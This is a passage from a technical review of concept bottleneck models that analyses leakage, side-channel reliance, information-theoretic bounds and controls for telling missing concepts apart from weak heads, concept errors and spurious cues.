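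On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty lowered this measure only from 18.5% to 17.6%, so the 70.5% accuracy it produced does not show how accurate a model with clean concept scores would be. Almudévar and colleagues say leakage remains difficult to remove completely when the data are highly varied. Uncertainty in the concept predictions may also contribute to the remaining 17.6%, because the predictions are only about 85% accurate and an uncertain score can reveal something about other attributes.

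### Trees and fixed heads

Other remedies restrict how the head can use the scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with the leakage test described in the previous section, and allows soft scores to split only the leaves where the true concept values are not enough. All other decisions stay free of leakage, and a person can see which decisions are affected.

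In one leaf, the available concepts could not separate two woodpeckers, the red-bellied and the red-headed. The soft score for "solid breast pattern" separated them at a threshold of 70%. The paper first calibrates its scores so that a score of 70% is right about 70% of the time. Readers can therefore interpret the split as "the breast looks less clearly solid", although it uses information that the hard value lacks.

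On the bird dataset with 45 concepts, this method raised the tree's accuracy from 46.5% to 47.4%. A tree that could use soft scores everywhere reached 55.6%. Entropy-Net, a small neural head that replaced the tree, reached 56.1% with hard concepts. Changing the head raised accuracy slightly more than allowing soft scores did, so a fair test of leakage has to keep the head fixed.

Rounding concept scores can even raise accuracy. With Entropy-Net, the independent training of Koh and colleagues gave 53.7% accuracy on unrounded scores, 2.3 points less than on the same scores rounded, probably because the head was trained only on 0s and 1s.

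Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own short list of concepts. If the model gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for the first branch and 0.8 for a particular species within that branch, it multiplies them to get 0.72 for the species, before a final adjustment for each class. The short lists mean that fewer scores can influence each decision, which limits how much the model can gain from irrelevant concepts. They report that the model matches the accuracy of ordinary CBMs with the same number of concepts. But the scores are still soft, so this result does not show what accuracy would be without leakage.

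The model in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* has no trained head. It scores each class by adding up the scores of the concepts that a fixed table assigns to that class. It reaches 85.98% accuracy on the birds, against 86.41% for a classifier on the same image features. The paper concludes that this design eliminates leakage, because two classes' scores can differ only through concepts that one class has and the other lacks.

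That argument applies to the head but not to the scores, which are still soft and are also trained to improve the class prediction. The concept labels carry class information too, since each training image is labelled only with concepts from its own class's list. A score for "pointed beak" could therefore come to indicate that the bird belongs to a species with that concept on its list. So the 0.4-point gap is not good evidence that keeping the scores clean barely reduces accuracy.

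### The accuracy that remains lost

Almudévar and colleagues report the accuracy of an unrestricted network on each dataset, which serves as a baseline for the clean models. The stochastic CBM matches it on the animal dataset. The autoregressive CBM is 1.9 points behind on the bird dataset and 3.2 points behind on CIFAR-10. On the two shape datasets, whose concepts provide little information about the answer, the best clean model is 75 and 70 points behind.

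The tree-based paper also trained black-box models. The next table uses its results with the Entropy-Net head. Morpho-MNIST describes handwritten digits by properties such as thickness and length, and the MIMIC task is to predict whether intensive-care patients will recover or die.

| Dataset | Black-box model | Joint soft CBM (λ = 0.1) | Hard CBM | Gap with hard concepts | Part recovered by the joint model |
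|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 45 concepts | 84.4% | 72.3% | 56.1% | 28.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Morpho-MNIST | 99.99% | 98.2% | 46.3% | 53.7 points | 51.9 points |
| MIMIC | 92.7% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 10.1 points | 1.1 points |

The joint model recovers nearly the whole gap on the digits but very little of it for the patients. An ordinary soft CBM can therefore hide very different shares of the accuracy lost to legibility, depending on the task. Some of the recovered accuracy comes from the head adapting to uncertain scores during joint training rather than from leakage.

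The accuracy gaps on the birds differ widely between the two papers, at 1.9 and 28.3 points. The papers use different subsets of the concepts, different networks and different heads. The tree-based paper's hard model also does not model dependence among concepts, so some of its 28.3-point gap may be recoverable without leakage. These results don't show how much each difference contributes.

Accuracy on the birds is lower under a stricter standard. Saralajew and colleagues required the evidence for each concept score to come from small patches of the photograph, so that the model could not judge a wing from the whole bird. A classifier trained on these scores reached 43% accuracy, compared with 72% when the scores could draw on the whole image. Training the scores on the species as well raised the classifier's accuracy but made the concept predictions less accurate.

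## How much must bypass the named concepts to recover accuracy?

Models that use only clean concept scores are often less accurate, and a side channel can close the gap. The amount that must pass through the side channel can mean the number of units in it, the bits of information they carry, or the share of answers that depend on them, and these can be very different. In the invented dataset of 400 birds, one unit that responds to the tail is enough to separate species A from species B. That unit must supply half a bit per bird on average, and disabling it changes 25% of the model's answers.

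A trained model may also send much more information through its side channel than the task requires, so the amount it sends by default can be a poor estimate of the minimum needed.

### Why counting units says little

The number of unnamed units, or width, is the easiest figure to report. But a single real-valued unit u could number the 200 bird species from 1 to 200. Identifying one of 200 species takes at most log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, and computers commonly store such a number in 32 bits. Even a linear head can read this code, by computing for each species k

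total for species k = k × u − k²/2

If u is 7, the totals are 24 for species 6, 24.5 for species 7 and 24 for species 8. The total is always highest for the species whose number is closest to u. A hybrid CBM with one free unit could therefore, in principle, match a black-box model without using any of its concepts.

Training may not find such a compact code, and the side channel's width affects what a model learns. Zabounidis and colleagues trained hybrid models with up to 64 free units. On CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 groups of five classes each, so once the group is known, the side channel only has to indicate one class out of five, which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. When the researchers supplied the true group, the plain hybrid model's accuracy peaked at about two free units and then fell. On the birds and the knee x-rays, whose concept sets are complete, it fell steadily as they added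 units. This fits their explanation that a wider side channel leaves more room for copies of the concepts, which the head can use instead of the concepts.

### Accuracy with 22 bird concepts

With only 22 bird concepts, the independent CBM of Espinosa Zarlenga reached 47.61% accuracy, against 73.31% for the hybrid with 500 free units. The 22 concepts make up seven groups, such as all the wing colours, chosen at random from the 28 in the full list. Better concept predictions cannot explain the 25.7-point gain, since average concept AUC was 0.939 in the independent model and 0.937 in the hybrid. The hybrid's training included a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts had their true values, which encouraged its head to use the concepts.

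The gap depends on how many concepts are on the list. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained ordinary soft CBMs with different numbers of bird concepts, and incomplete lists lowered the accuracy of independent models more than that of models that allow more leakage. With all 112 concepts, the independent CBM of Koh and colleagues reached 76.0%, more than this hybrid, although it used a different image network.

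The named concepts still mattered in the hybrid with 500 free units. Both heads are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.31 of the five, while two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the extra penalty in training, the hybrid shared only 2.01. This supports the claim that the hybrid trained with the penalty uses its concepts much as the independent model does. It doesn't show how much the hybrid relies on its side channel, because hundreds of small weights can together matter more than five large ones.

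### How many bits are missing

Fano's inequality turns an error rate into a limit on the missing information. If a model picks one of K classes and is wrong with probability Pₑ, then

H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(K − 1)

Here Y is the correct class and Ŷ is the model's answer. The term h(Pₑ) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and the last term is the most uncertainty there can be about which other class is correct. The 22-concept task still has all 200 species, and the independent CBM is wrong 52.39% of the time, so

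H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ 0.998 + 0.5239 × 7.637 ≈ 5.0 bits

The model computes its answer from the concept scores, so the scores leave at most 5.0 bits of uncertainty about the species.

The true figure is probably much lower. Fano's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a wrong answer leaves the other 199 species equally likely. If the model confused each bird with only four similar species, the limit would be about 2.0 bits. The calculation also uses only the final answer, and the scores behind that answer may narrow the choice further. Some of the uncertainty comes from mistakes in the predicted concepts, which a better concept predictor could correct without adding concepts to the list.

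Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, provide a case in which the missing information can be calculated exactly. FashionMNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing in ten equally common classes. They used eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". The true concept values identify trousers, dresses, coats and bags. But T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same values, and so do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. A head that knows only the true concepts can get four classes right and guess among three in the remaining cases, which gives 60% accuracy. The missing information is

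0.6 × log₂ 3 = 0.95 bits

For an accuracy of 60% on ten classes, Fano's inequality gives a limit of 2.24 bits, more than twice the true amount.

The model of Kalampalikis and colleagues reached 57.10% accuracy with no side channel and 92.43% with a side channel of ten numbers, one per class. A black-box model reached 92.70%. An average of less than one bit per picture is therefore enough to close almost all of the gap.

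Accuracy also sets a loose minimum on how much information a side channel must carry. A yes-or-no unit lets the head choose between two answers for each set of concept scores. The second answer cannot be right more often than the best single answer, so the unit can at most double the accuracy. If 47.61% is the best that the 22 concepts allow, one such unit could raise it to at most 95.2%. The accuracy figures therefore do not rule out that a single well-chosen unit could match the accuracy reached with the 500 units. Whether it could depends on how many species share the same concept values. For the clothing, one yes-or-no unit could reach only 80%, because it could separate only two of the three classes in each group.

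### How many answers have to depend on the side channel

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of answers that stay the same when the side channel is disabled. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right in normal use and a share *b* right with the side channel disabled. At least a − b of its answers must then be right only in normal use, and each of these changes when the side channel is disabled. It follows that

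SIS ≤ 1 − (a − b)

Therefore, the larger the legibility cost, the more a model must rely on its side channel to recover the accuracy. The next table applies this to three experiments, using the accuracy of a separate model without a side channel as *b*. This choice assumes that no other model could do better with the same concepts.

| Dataset and concepts | Unnamed units | Missing information | Accuracy without side channel | Accuracy with side channel | Answers that must depend on it |
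|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 10 | 0.95 bits | 57.10% | 92.43% | at least 35% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | up to 64 | 2.32 bits | 11% | 60% | at least 49% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 500 | at most 5.0 bits | 47.61% | 73.31% | at least 26% |

The bird model has by far the widest side channel but the lowest minimum reliance. The missing-information figures for the first two datasets include only what the true concepts leave out, while the figure for the birds also includes errors in the predicted concepts.

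Trained models can rely on their side channels far more than this minimum. With the complete set of 112 bird concepts, the hybrid model of Zabounidis and colleagues was only four points more accurate than an ordinary CBM, so it needed its free units for at least 4% of its answers. But scrambling those units lowered its accuracy by 75 points, so at least 75% of its answers changed. Ordinary training reduces error with no penalty for using the side channel, so nothing limits a model's reliance on it to the minimum.

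### Penalising reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra add such a cost, which they call SIS regularisation. Training maximises

log p(y|c,x) + α log p(c|x) − β × D

The first two terms reward correct answers and correct concepts. D measures how much the model's answer probabilities change when a fixed value replaces the side channel's output, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The invented birds show what the penalty does. The concepts leave species A and B equally likely, so without the side channel the correct one gets a probability of 0.5. Suppose the side channel raises this to q, and D is the total variation distance, one of the measures that Debot and Marra suggest. For two options, D is simply q − 0.5, and the model has to maximise

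ln q − β(q − 0.5)

For β up to 1, the best q is 1, so the model uses the side channel fully. At β = 1.25 the best q is 0.8, and from β = 2 it is 0.5, so the side channel no longer affects the answer. For species C and D, which the concepts already identify, using the side channel gains nothing and incurs a penalty for any β above zero. A small penalty can therefore remove unnecessary reliance on the side channel, while a larger one starts to reduce accuracy.

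Debot and Marra tested five designs. Two have neural heads (a hybrid model and the concept embedding model), and three have readable heads (a hybrid model with a linear head, the Deep Concept Reasoner and Concept Memory Reasoner). For each design, they tried 13 penalty weights between 0 and 5 and plotted accuracy against SIS for the settings that no other setting beat on both measures. All the models used hard concepts, and the error on the answer could not change the concept predictor, so the results concern only the side channel.

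On CelebA, the task was to predict whether a person is male, young or attractive from the other labels, which are not sufficient. Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS. Adding the penalty made them much less dependent on the side channel, and the strength of the penalty determined how much accuracy they lost. The most accurate linear models reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. In the head that predicts "young", much of the weight moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair".

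This result suggests that the linear model had been using its side channel for much information that the concepts could have supplied. But 0.19 points is not a measure of the cost of legibility, because the penalised model still has a side channel. Weights also measure reliance only indirectly, since a unit's influence depends on how much its value varies as well as on its weight.

On MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are sufficient for the task, the results depended on the head. Models with neural heads still used the side channel heavily when trained only for accuracy. This was unnecessary, since with the penalty they reached high accuracy almost without it.

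The readable heads were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. In this experiment each possible sum is a separate yes-or-no output, and a linear head cannot answer a question such as "is the sum 7?" from the digits alone, because the answer is "yes" only for a value in the middle of the range. A linear head that picked the sum with the highest score could add the digits, using the same formula as for the 200 numbered species. The minimum that must bypass the concepts therefore depends partly on the head and how it chooses an answer.

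Even with its side channel disabled, Concept Memory Reasoner can represent addition if it has enough rules, because it applies them all at once and outputs "yes" if any rule does, but its training did not find those rules. Debot and Marra then added rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts and sums, and had the model learn three more. This version was almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of its side channel. The original model's dependence therefore came from how it learned its rules, not from missing concepts or the form of the rules.

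### Side channels that do not repeat the concepts

A designer can instead try to stop the side channel from carrying information that the concepts already contain. Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- Decorrelation adds a penalty for any covariance between a concept and a free unit.
- Whitening rescales and rotates the concept scores and free units together until they are approximately uncorrelated.
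- The mutual-information method trains a second network to predict the free units from the concepts. It penalises the model if these predictions fit the units of the same image better than those of other images.

Decorrelation and whitening remove only linear relationships. Suppose a free unit is 0 for every bird without red wings, −1 for half of the birds with them, and 1 for the other half. The unit and the concept have zero correlation, but the unit always reveals whether a bird has red wings. The mutual-information method can detect this nonlinear relationship if its second network is good enough.

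The table shows accuracy in normal use, with the concepts scrambled and with the free units scrambled, again by swapping values between images.

| Model | CIFAR-100: normal | CIFAR-100: concepts scrambled | CIFAR-100: units scrambled | Birds: normal | Birds: concepts scrambled | Birds: units scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 11% | 1% | – | 75% | 2% | – |
| Plain hybrid | 60% | 59% | 2% | 79% | 75% | 4% |
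| Decorrelation | 60% | 59% | 2% | 79% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 60% | 59% | 2% | 79% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information | 60% | 8% | 11% | 76% | 19% | 44% |

On CIFAR-100, decorrelation and whitening made no difference to the scrambling results, but the mutual-information method made a large difference without any loss of accuracy. With its free units scrambled, that model scored 11%, the same as the ordinary CBM. This would be expected if the units mainly indicated which of the five classes in a group was correct. The units probably still held some information about the group, because accuracy with scrambled concepts was 8%. Without that information, it should have been at most about 5%, the chance that concepts from another image would indicate the right group.

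Scrambling the free units lowered the accuracy of the mutual-information model from 76% to 44%, so they still overlapped a good deal with the concepts. The bird concepts determine the species, so units completely independent of the concepts would carry no information about the species, and scrambling them should not affect accuracy.

Reducing the overlap can also lower accuracy. On the knee x-rays, the mutual-information model reached 67%, compared with 72% for the plain hybrid and 69% for the ordinary CBM. However, *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach restored reliance on the concepts without reducing predictive performance across five datasets, including the birds, CIFAR-100 and the knee x-rays.

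Debot and Marra argue that removing the overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a model independent of its side channel. Even without overlap, the side channel can still carry any information that the concepts lack, and the head can rely on that information for every answer. Removing the overlap isn't necessary because a head can make no use of the side channel, whatever it contains.

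Removing the overlap can even do harm when the concepts are complete. Concept Memory Reasoner uses its side channel to choose a rule, and the best choice may depend on the concepts. If the side channel could carry nothing related to them, it would have no useful information and would in effect choose at random. Yet the model's original answers could have been independent of the side channel by Debot and Marra's measure, if applying all the rules at once gave the same results.

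### Switching the side channel off during training

Kalampalikis and colleagues apply dropout to the whole side channel, setting its output to zero with probability p at each training step. When they do, the head has to answer from the concepts alone. They also use an expert's diagram to restrict which concepts can influence each other and each class. For the results below, p was 0.9 for the clothing dataset with eight concepts and 0.8 for the other datasets. The CelebA task was to predict whether a person is smiling.

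| Dataset and concepts | Black-box model | No side channel | With side channel | Loss when side channel is scrambled | Loss when concepts are scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 92.70% | 57.10% | 92.43% | 35 points | 59 points |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 92.70% | 92.31% | 92.38% | 3 points | 72 points |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 74.85% | 71.13% | 72.93% | 1 point | 72 points |
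| CelebA, 7 concepts | 78.09% | 81.02% | 79.99% | 0 points | 30 points |

With only eight clothing concepts, scrambling the side channel lowers accuracy by 35 points to about 57%, close to the accuracy of the model with no side channel. Adding three concepts about the season makes the list complete, and the side channel then contributes almost nothing. The side channel therefore contributes roughly what the concepts leave out.

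With eight concepts, the dropout probability p had to reach about 0.75 before scrambling the concepts reduced accuracy more than scrambling the side channel did. With 11 concepts the threshold was about 0.3, so without dropout the model depended mainly on its side channel even though the concept list was complete.

Kalampalikis and colleagues were surprised that the model with eight clothing concepts stayed as accurate as a black-box model even at p = 0.99. The training objective offers an explanation. On average, dropout minimises

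p × error without the side channel + (1 − p) × error with it

A flexible enough model can make the errors with the side channel on and off both small. For species A and B, it can give each a probability of 0.5 when the side channel is off and still choose the right one with full confidence when it is on. This is the best solution for any dropout rate p below 1, so a high rate does not mean the model rarely depends on its side channel. Dropout improves the answers from the concepts alone, while SIS regularisation directly penalises any difference between the two sets of answers.

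The comparison by Debot and Marra fits this account. In their hybrid model with a neural head on CelebA, dropout could raise SIS only so far without reducing accuracy. Another method, which trains part of the head to predict the answer from concepts alone and adds the side channel's contribution to that prediction, raised SIS only slightly. SIS regularisation raised it more than either, but it was designed to improve this score, and the comparison covers one model on one dataset.

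Low reliance on a side channel is little evidence that a model relies on its named concepts if the concept scores leak. A soft CBM with the same eight clothing concepts and no side channel reached 91.14% accuracy, although the concepts' true values allow only 60%. At least 31 points of its accuracy therefore came from leakage. Two CBMs with hard concepts reached 53.76% and 58.23%. Kalampalikis and colleagues kept soft scores but let each concept influence only the classes it applies to, so "shoes" could not help identify a shirt. Without its side channel, their model stayed below 60%.

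## Does a heavily used side channel prove that concepts are missing?

If many of a model's answers depend on its side channel, the obvious explanation is that the list of concepts leaves something out. For the invented species A and B this is correct, because they differ only in their tails and no concept describes the tail. But other causes can make a model depend on its side channel just as heavily:

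- The head may be too weak to combine the named concepts in the way the task requires, so the side channel supplies the combinations ready-made.
- The concept predictor may make mistakes, which the side channel repairs.
- The side channel may carry a spurious cue, something that goes along with the answer in the training data but not in general, such as the background of a photograph.
- The model may use the side channel out of habit. Here that means the named concepts would have done as well, but ordinary training has no penalty for going around them.

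### When the head cannot combine the concepts

The rule "red wing or long beak, but not both" is an exclusive or (XOR), which Debot and Marra use to illustrate a weak head. Suppose a bird migrates exactly when it fits this rule, and all four combinations of wing and beak are equally common.

| Red wing (c₁) | Long beak (c₂) | Migrates (y) | Red wing only (u₁) | Long beak only (u₂) | u₁ + u₂ − 0.5 |
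|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A linear head computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. To get all four rows right, it would need

b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, which contradicts the last condition. The best a linear head can do is three rows out of four, or 75%.

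A side channel supplies two units, u₁ and u₂, which a neural network computes from the photograph. The head adds them and subtracts 0.5, as in the last column, and gets every bird right without giving the concepts any weight. Disabling the side channel by fixing both units at their average of 0.25 makes the total zero for every bird. All the birds then get the same answer, so half of the answers change and the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is 50%.

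Another side channel for the same task has a single unit u, which is 1 when both concepts are present. The head computes c₁ + c₂ − 2u − 0.5, which also classifies every bird correctly. Fixing u at 0, its most common value, changes the answer only for birds with both concepts, so SIS is 75%. Two perfectly accurate models with the same weakness in the head can therefore differ by 25 points in how much they appear to depend on their side channels.

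In both models the two concepts determine the label, so the concept set is complete. Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score that reflects this:

completeness = I(y;c) ÷ I(y;c,x)

The score divides the information that the concepts give about the label by the information that the concepts and the input give together. In the XOR example, both quantities are 1 bit, so the score is 1. For the 400 birds of the first section, the concepts supply 1.5 of the 2 bits needed, so the score is 0.75 if the photograph determines the species. SIS was 75% for those birds and 50% for the first XOR model, so the XOR model depended more on its side channel than the bird model did, even though only the bird model was missing concepts.

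Debot and Marra object that completeness does not measure interpretability, because it can be 1 even when the head uses a single unnamed unit and none of the concepts. That is a good reason not to replace SIS with completeness, but completeness is more relevant than SIS for deciding whether a concept is missing.

Adding "exactly one of red wing and long beak" to the concept list would let a linear head succeed, so one could call it a missing concept. But it adds no information about the bird, because a person can already work it out from the two values on the list.

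### Mistakes, spurious cues and habit

Now suppose that the label is whether the wing is red. The concept predictor gets the wing's color wrong in the 10% of photographs taken in strong sunlight. A free unit detects strong sunlight, and the head reverses the predicted concept whenever that unit is on. The model is always right, compared with 90% of the time without the side channel. The vocabulary already contains the only concept the label needs, and a better concept predictor would make the side channel unnecessary.

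The bird data show that the gap can change a great deal while the vocabulary stays the same. Saralajew and colleagues trained concept embedding models, which pass the head a vector for each concept, and then fitted a new linear classifier to the concept scores alone. With the voted labels, the full model reached 76.9% accuracy and the scores-only classifier reached 69.7%, a difference of 7.2 points. With the original label for each image, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%, a difference of 15.3 points. Both versions used the same 112 concepts, but the original labels are harder to predict (concept accuracy fell from 94.9% to 79.8%) and no longer determine the species.

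These differences are only rough measures of what the vectors add. The same test gave a difference of 3.6 points with the voted labels for an ordinary CBM, which has no second path. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this comes from comparing a jointly trained head with one fitted afterwards. They also found that a linear classifier could recover roughly the full model's accuracy from the vectors, and take this as evidence that the classifier was not the limiting factor. But the vectors may already contain combinations like u₁ and u₂, which a linear classifier could not form from the scores, so a weak classifier remains a possible explanation.

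A spurious cue can look exactly like a missing concept. Suppose that 90% of the photographs of species A show water in the background and 90% of those of species B show grass. A side channel that detects water gets 180 of these 200 birds right, which raises accuracy on all 400 from 75% to 95%. The background also supplies 0.53 bits of information about whether a bird is an A or a B, so I(Y;X|C), the usual measure of incompleteness, is above zero. Mutual information depends only on statistical associations in the data, so it cannot distinguish a feature of the bird, such as its tail, from a feature of the background, such as a pond. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a general limitation of neural networks rather than a fault specific to concept models.

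A model can learn to rely on a side channel even when it merely copies a concept. Suppose the answer is the wing's colour, the concept score c is 1 for a red wing and −1 otherwise, and the side channel is a single unit u = 3c. A linear head computes w₁c + w₂u. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ stays three times w₁. The side channel then contributes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much as the concept, or 90% of the total, although it adds no new information.

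How much a model appears to need its side channel depends on the test. If half of the wings are red, scrambling u between photographs makes the answers follow the wing colour of the wrong bird, and accuracy drops to 50%. Setting u to its average of zero changes no answers, because c still gives the total the right sign. Scrambling feeds the head false information instead of removing information, so it can make a redundant side channel look indispensable. The hybrid bird model of Zabounidis and colleagues lost 75 points under scrambling, even though its concept set was complete.

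Changing only the training objective can show how much a model's use of the side channel comes from how it was trained rather than from missing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for wrong predictions when his hybrid bird model was given the true concepts. With this penalty, the model weighted the concepts much more like an independent CBM does, although its vocabulary and free units stayed the same. He suggests that networks favour simple solutions, and that once training supplies the true concepts, using them is simpler than learning to encode them again elsewhere.

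He also applied this penalty to an ordinary network, overwriting 22 of its neurons with the true concept values. No part of the training objective required those neurons to match the concepts, but they learned to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This result fits his explanation but does not test it directly. It does show that the training objective can strongly affect where a network encodes information about a concept.

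### Does a small gap mean a nearly complete vocabulary?

Conversely, a small accuracy gap may not mean that the list of concepts is nearly complete. Leakage let a soft CBM nearly match the black-box model on the clothing pictures despite an incomplete list. Debole and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They tested models trained with concept labels from vision-language models, and found that the tested models often predicted the right task label from poor concepts. Accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated. To illustrate, they describe a model that wrongly detects a necktie and still uses it to tell male from female celebrities.

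The inference can fail even if the concept values are perfect and nothing leaks. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, prove a theorem about the best accuracy that any head can reach from the true values of the known concepts. In their model, concepts are continuous numbers that follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The task score is a weighted sum

τ = ψₖ·k + ψᵤ·u + noise

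where k holds the known concepts, u holds the unknown ones, and ψₖ and ψᵤ are their weights in the task. The label is "yes" if τ is above zero. The theorem gives

best accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) ÷ (T₄ + σ²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the other terms divide up the signal:

- T₁ = ψₖᵀBₖₖψₖ is the signal in the known concepts themselves, where Bₖₖ holds their variances and covariances.
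- T₂ = ψₖᵀBₖᵤψᵤ depends on the covariances Bₖᵤ between known and unknown concepts. It is positive if the part of the unknown signal that the known concepts can predict reinforces the known signal, and negative if the two work against each other.
- T₃ = ψᵤᵀBᵤₖBₖₖ⁻¹Bₖᵤψᵤ is the strength of that predictable part, or the recoverable unknown signal.
- T₄ = ψᵤᵀVψᵤ is the unrecoverable unknown signal, where V is the variation in the unknown concepts that remains once the known ones are fixed.

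The formula comes from splitting τ into two independent parts, S, the best prediction of τ from the known concepts, and R, the remainder. The numerator is the variance of S, and the denominator is the variance of R. The best head answers "yes" when S is positive, and it is wrong when R has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than S.

If we plot each case as a point with coordinates S and R, each divided by its standard deviation, the points form a round cloud and the wrong answers fill two opposite wedges. If S and R have equal variance, each wedge covers 45 of the 360 degrees, so 25% of the answers are wrong. As the variance of S grows relative to that of R, the wedges narrow.

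### One missing concept, many gaps

The simplest case has one known concept and one unknown concept. Both have a task weight of 1, the known concept has a variance of 1, the unrecoverable variance is 1 and there is no noise. If b is the covariance between the two concepts, then T₁ = 1, T₂ = b, T₃ = b² and T₄ = 1. The numerator is 1 + 2b + b² = (1 + b)², so

best accuracy = ½ + arctan|1 + b| ÷ π

| Covariance b | T₁ | 2T₂ | T₃ | T₄ | Accuracy from the known concept | Accuracy from both | Gap |
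|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 65% | 100% | 35 points |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 92% | 100% | 8 points |

Every row is missing exactly one concept, with the same task weight and unrecoverable variance, yet the gap ranges from 8 to 50 points. At b = 3, the known concept is a good proxy for the unknown one. At b = −1, a higher value of the known concept raises τ directly but on average comes with a lower value of the unknown one, and the two effects cancel. Someone who tested the known concept alone would find it useless, although it matters as much to the task as in the other rows.

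The size of a gap doesn't show how many concepts are missing either. Suppose the single unknown concept is replaced by a hundred independent ones, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.1, and all unrelated to the known concept. T₄ is then 100 × 0.1² = 1, so accuracy is again 75%. Adding any one of them would raise accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a researcher who tried candidates one at a time could easily conclude that nothing important was missing.

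Noise can produce the same 75% with no missing concept. If T₄ is 0 and σ² is 1, the known concept and a model given the full input both give 75%, so the gap is zero. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call a concept set incomplete if H(Y|C) is above zero. That definition makes the concept set in the noisy task incomplete, although no further concept could help. Using I(Y;X|C) instead of H(Y|C) avoids this problem if the input contains no information about the noise.

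Parisini and colleagues also trained models on 600 artificial datasets with 50 concepts each, of which 10 to 40 were known. They studied frustration, which occurs when an unknown concept's relationships with two known concepts conflict with the relationship between those two. In their example, people who believe the Earth is flat expect that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but someone who dives into the ocean can get closer to both. Frustration lowered the CBMs' accuracy, but the black-box models did about as well with frustrating unknown concepts as with ones that reinforced the known relationships. The gap between the CBMs and the black-box models therefore widened without the task becoming harder.

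Frustration also made the model predict the *known* concepts less accurately. A missing concept can therefore cause errors in the known ones, at least under the joint training used here, so the two explanations are not always separate.

The exact percentages depend on the theorem's assumptions, but many concepts are yes-or-no properties, and real tasks need not be weighted sums. Parisini and colleagues defend the linearity assumption because CBMs often have linear heads and embeddings often represent concepts approximately linearly. Regardless, a single counterexample is enough to show that a gap's size does not determine how much of the vocabulary is missing.

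### Controls that separate the explanations

Researchers can test the rival explanations one at a time. A missing concept becomes the best explanation only when the alternatives fail.

| Control | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Train a flexible new head on the true concept values | It matches the full model | A missing concept as the reason for the side channel's gain |
| Give the same type of head true instead of predicted values | Accuracy stays the same | Concept errors |
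| Train a stronger head on the same hard concepts | Accuracy stays the same | A weak head |
| Penalise use of the side channel | Accuracy falls along with reliance | Habit as the whole explanation |
| Test on data where a suspected cue no longer goes with the answer | The full model stays accurate | That spurious cue |

The first three controls split the accuracy gap of a model without a side channel into parts:

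gap = (black box − strong head on true values) + (strong head on true values − weak head on true values) + (weak head on true values − weak head on predicted values)

The first bracket reflects information outside the concepts, whether a missing concept or a spurious cue. The second reflects the head's limits, and the third reflects concept errors. In the XOR example with perfect concept predictions, the three brackets are 0, 25 and 0 points. For the eight clothing concepts of Kalampalikis and colleagues, the black-box model reached 92.7% and the true concepts allow 60%, so 32.7 points of the gap come from information outside the concepts. The other 2.9 points come from concept errors or the head's limits.

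The true values of the 112 voted bird concepts identify every species, so even a linear head can reach 100% accuracy by picking the species with the nearest profile. The black-box network of Koh and colleagues reached 82.5%, and their independent CBM reached 76.0%. The 6.5-point gap splits into −17.5 points from outside the concepts, 0 from the head and 24 from concept errors. The first term is negative because the voted labels identify the species whatever the photograph shows.

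This control therefore depends on the quality of the labels. Saralajew and colleagues reached only 37.5% with the original labels. A weak head is an unlikely reason, since their classifiers included a two-layer network and boosted decision trees, but the control can't show whether the cause is missing concepts or wrong labels.

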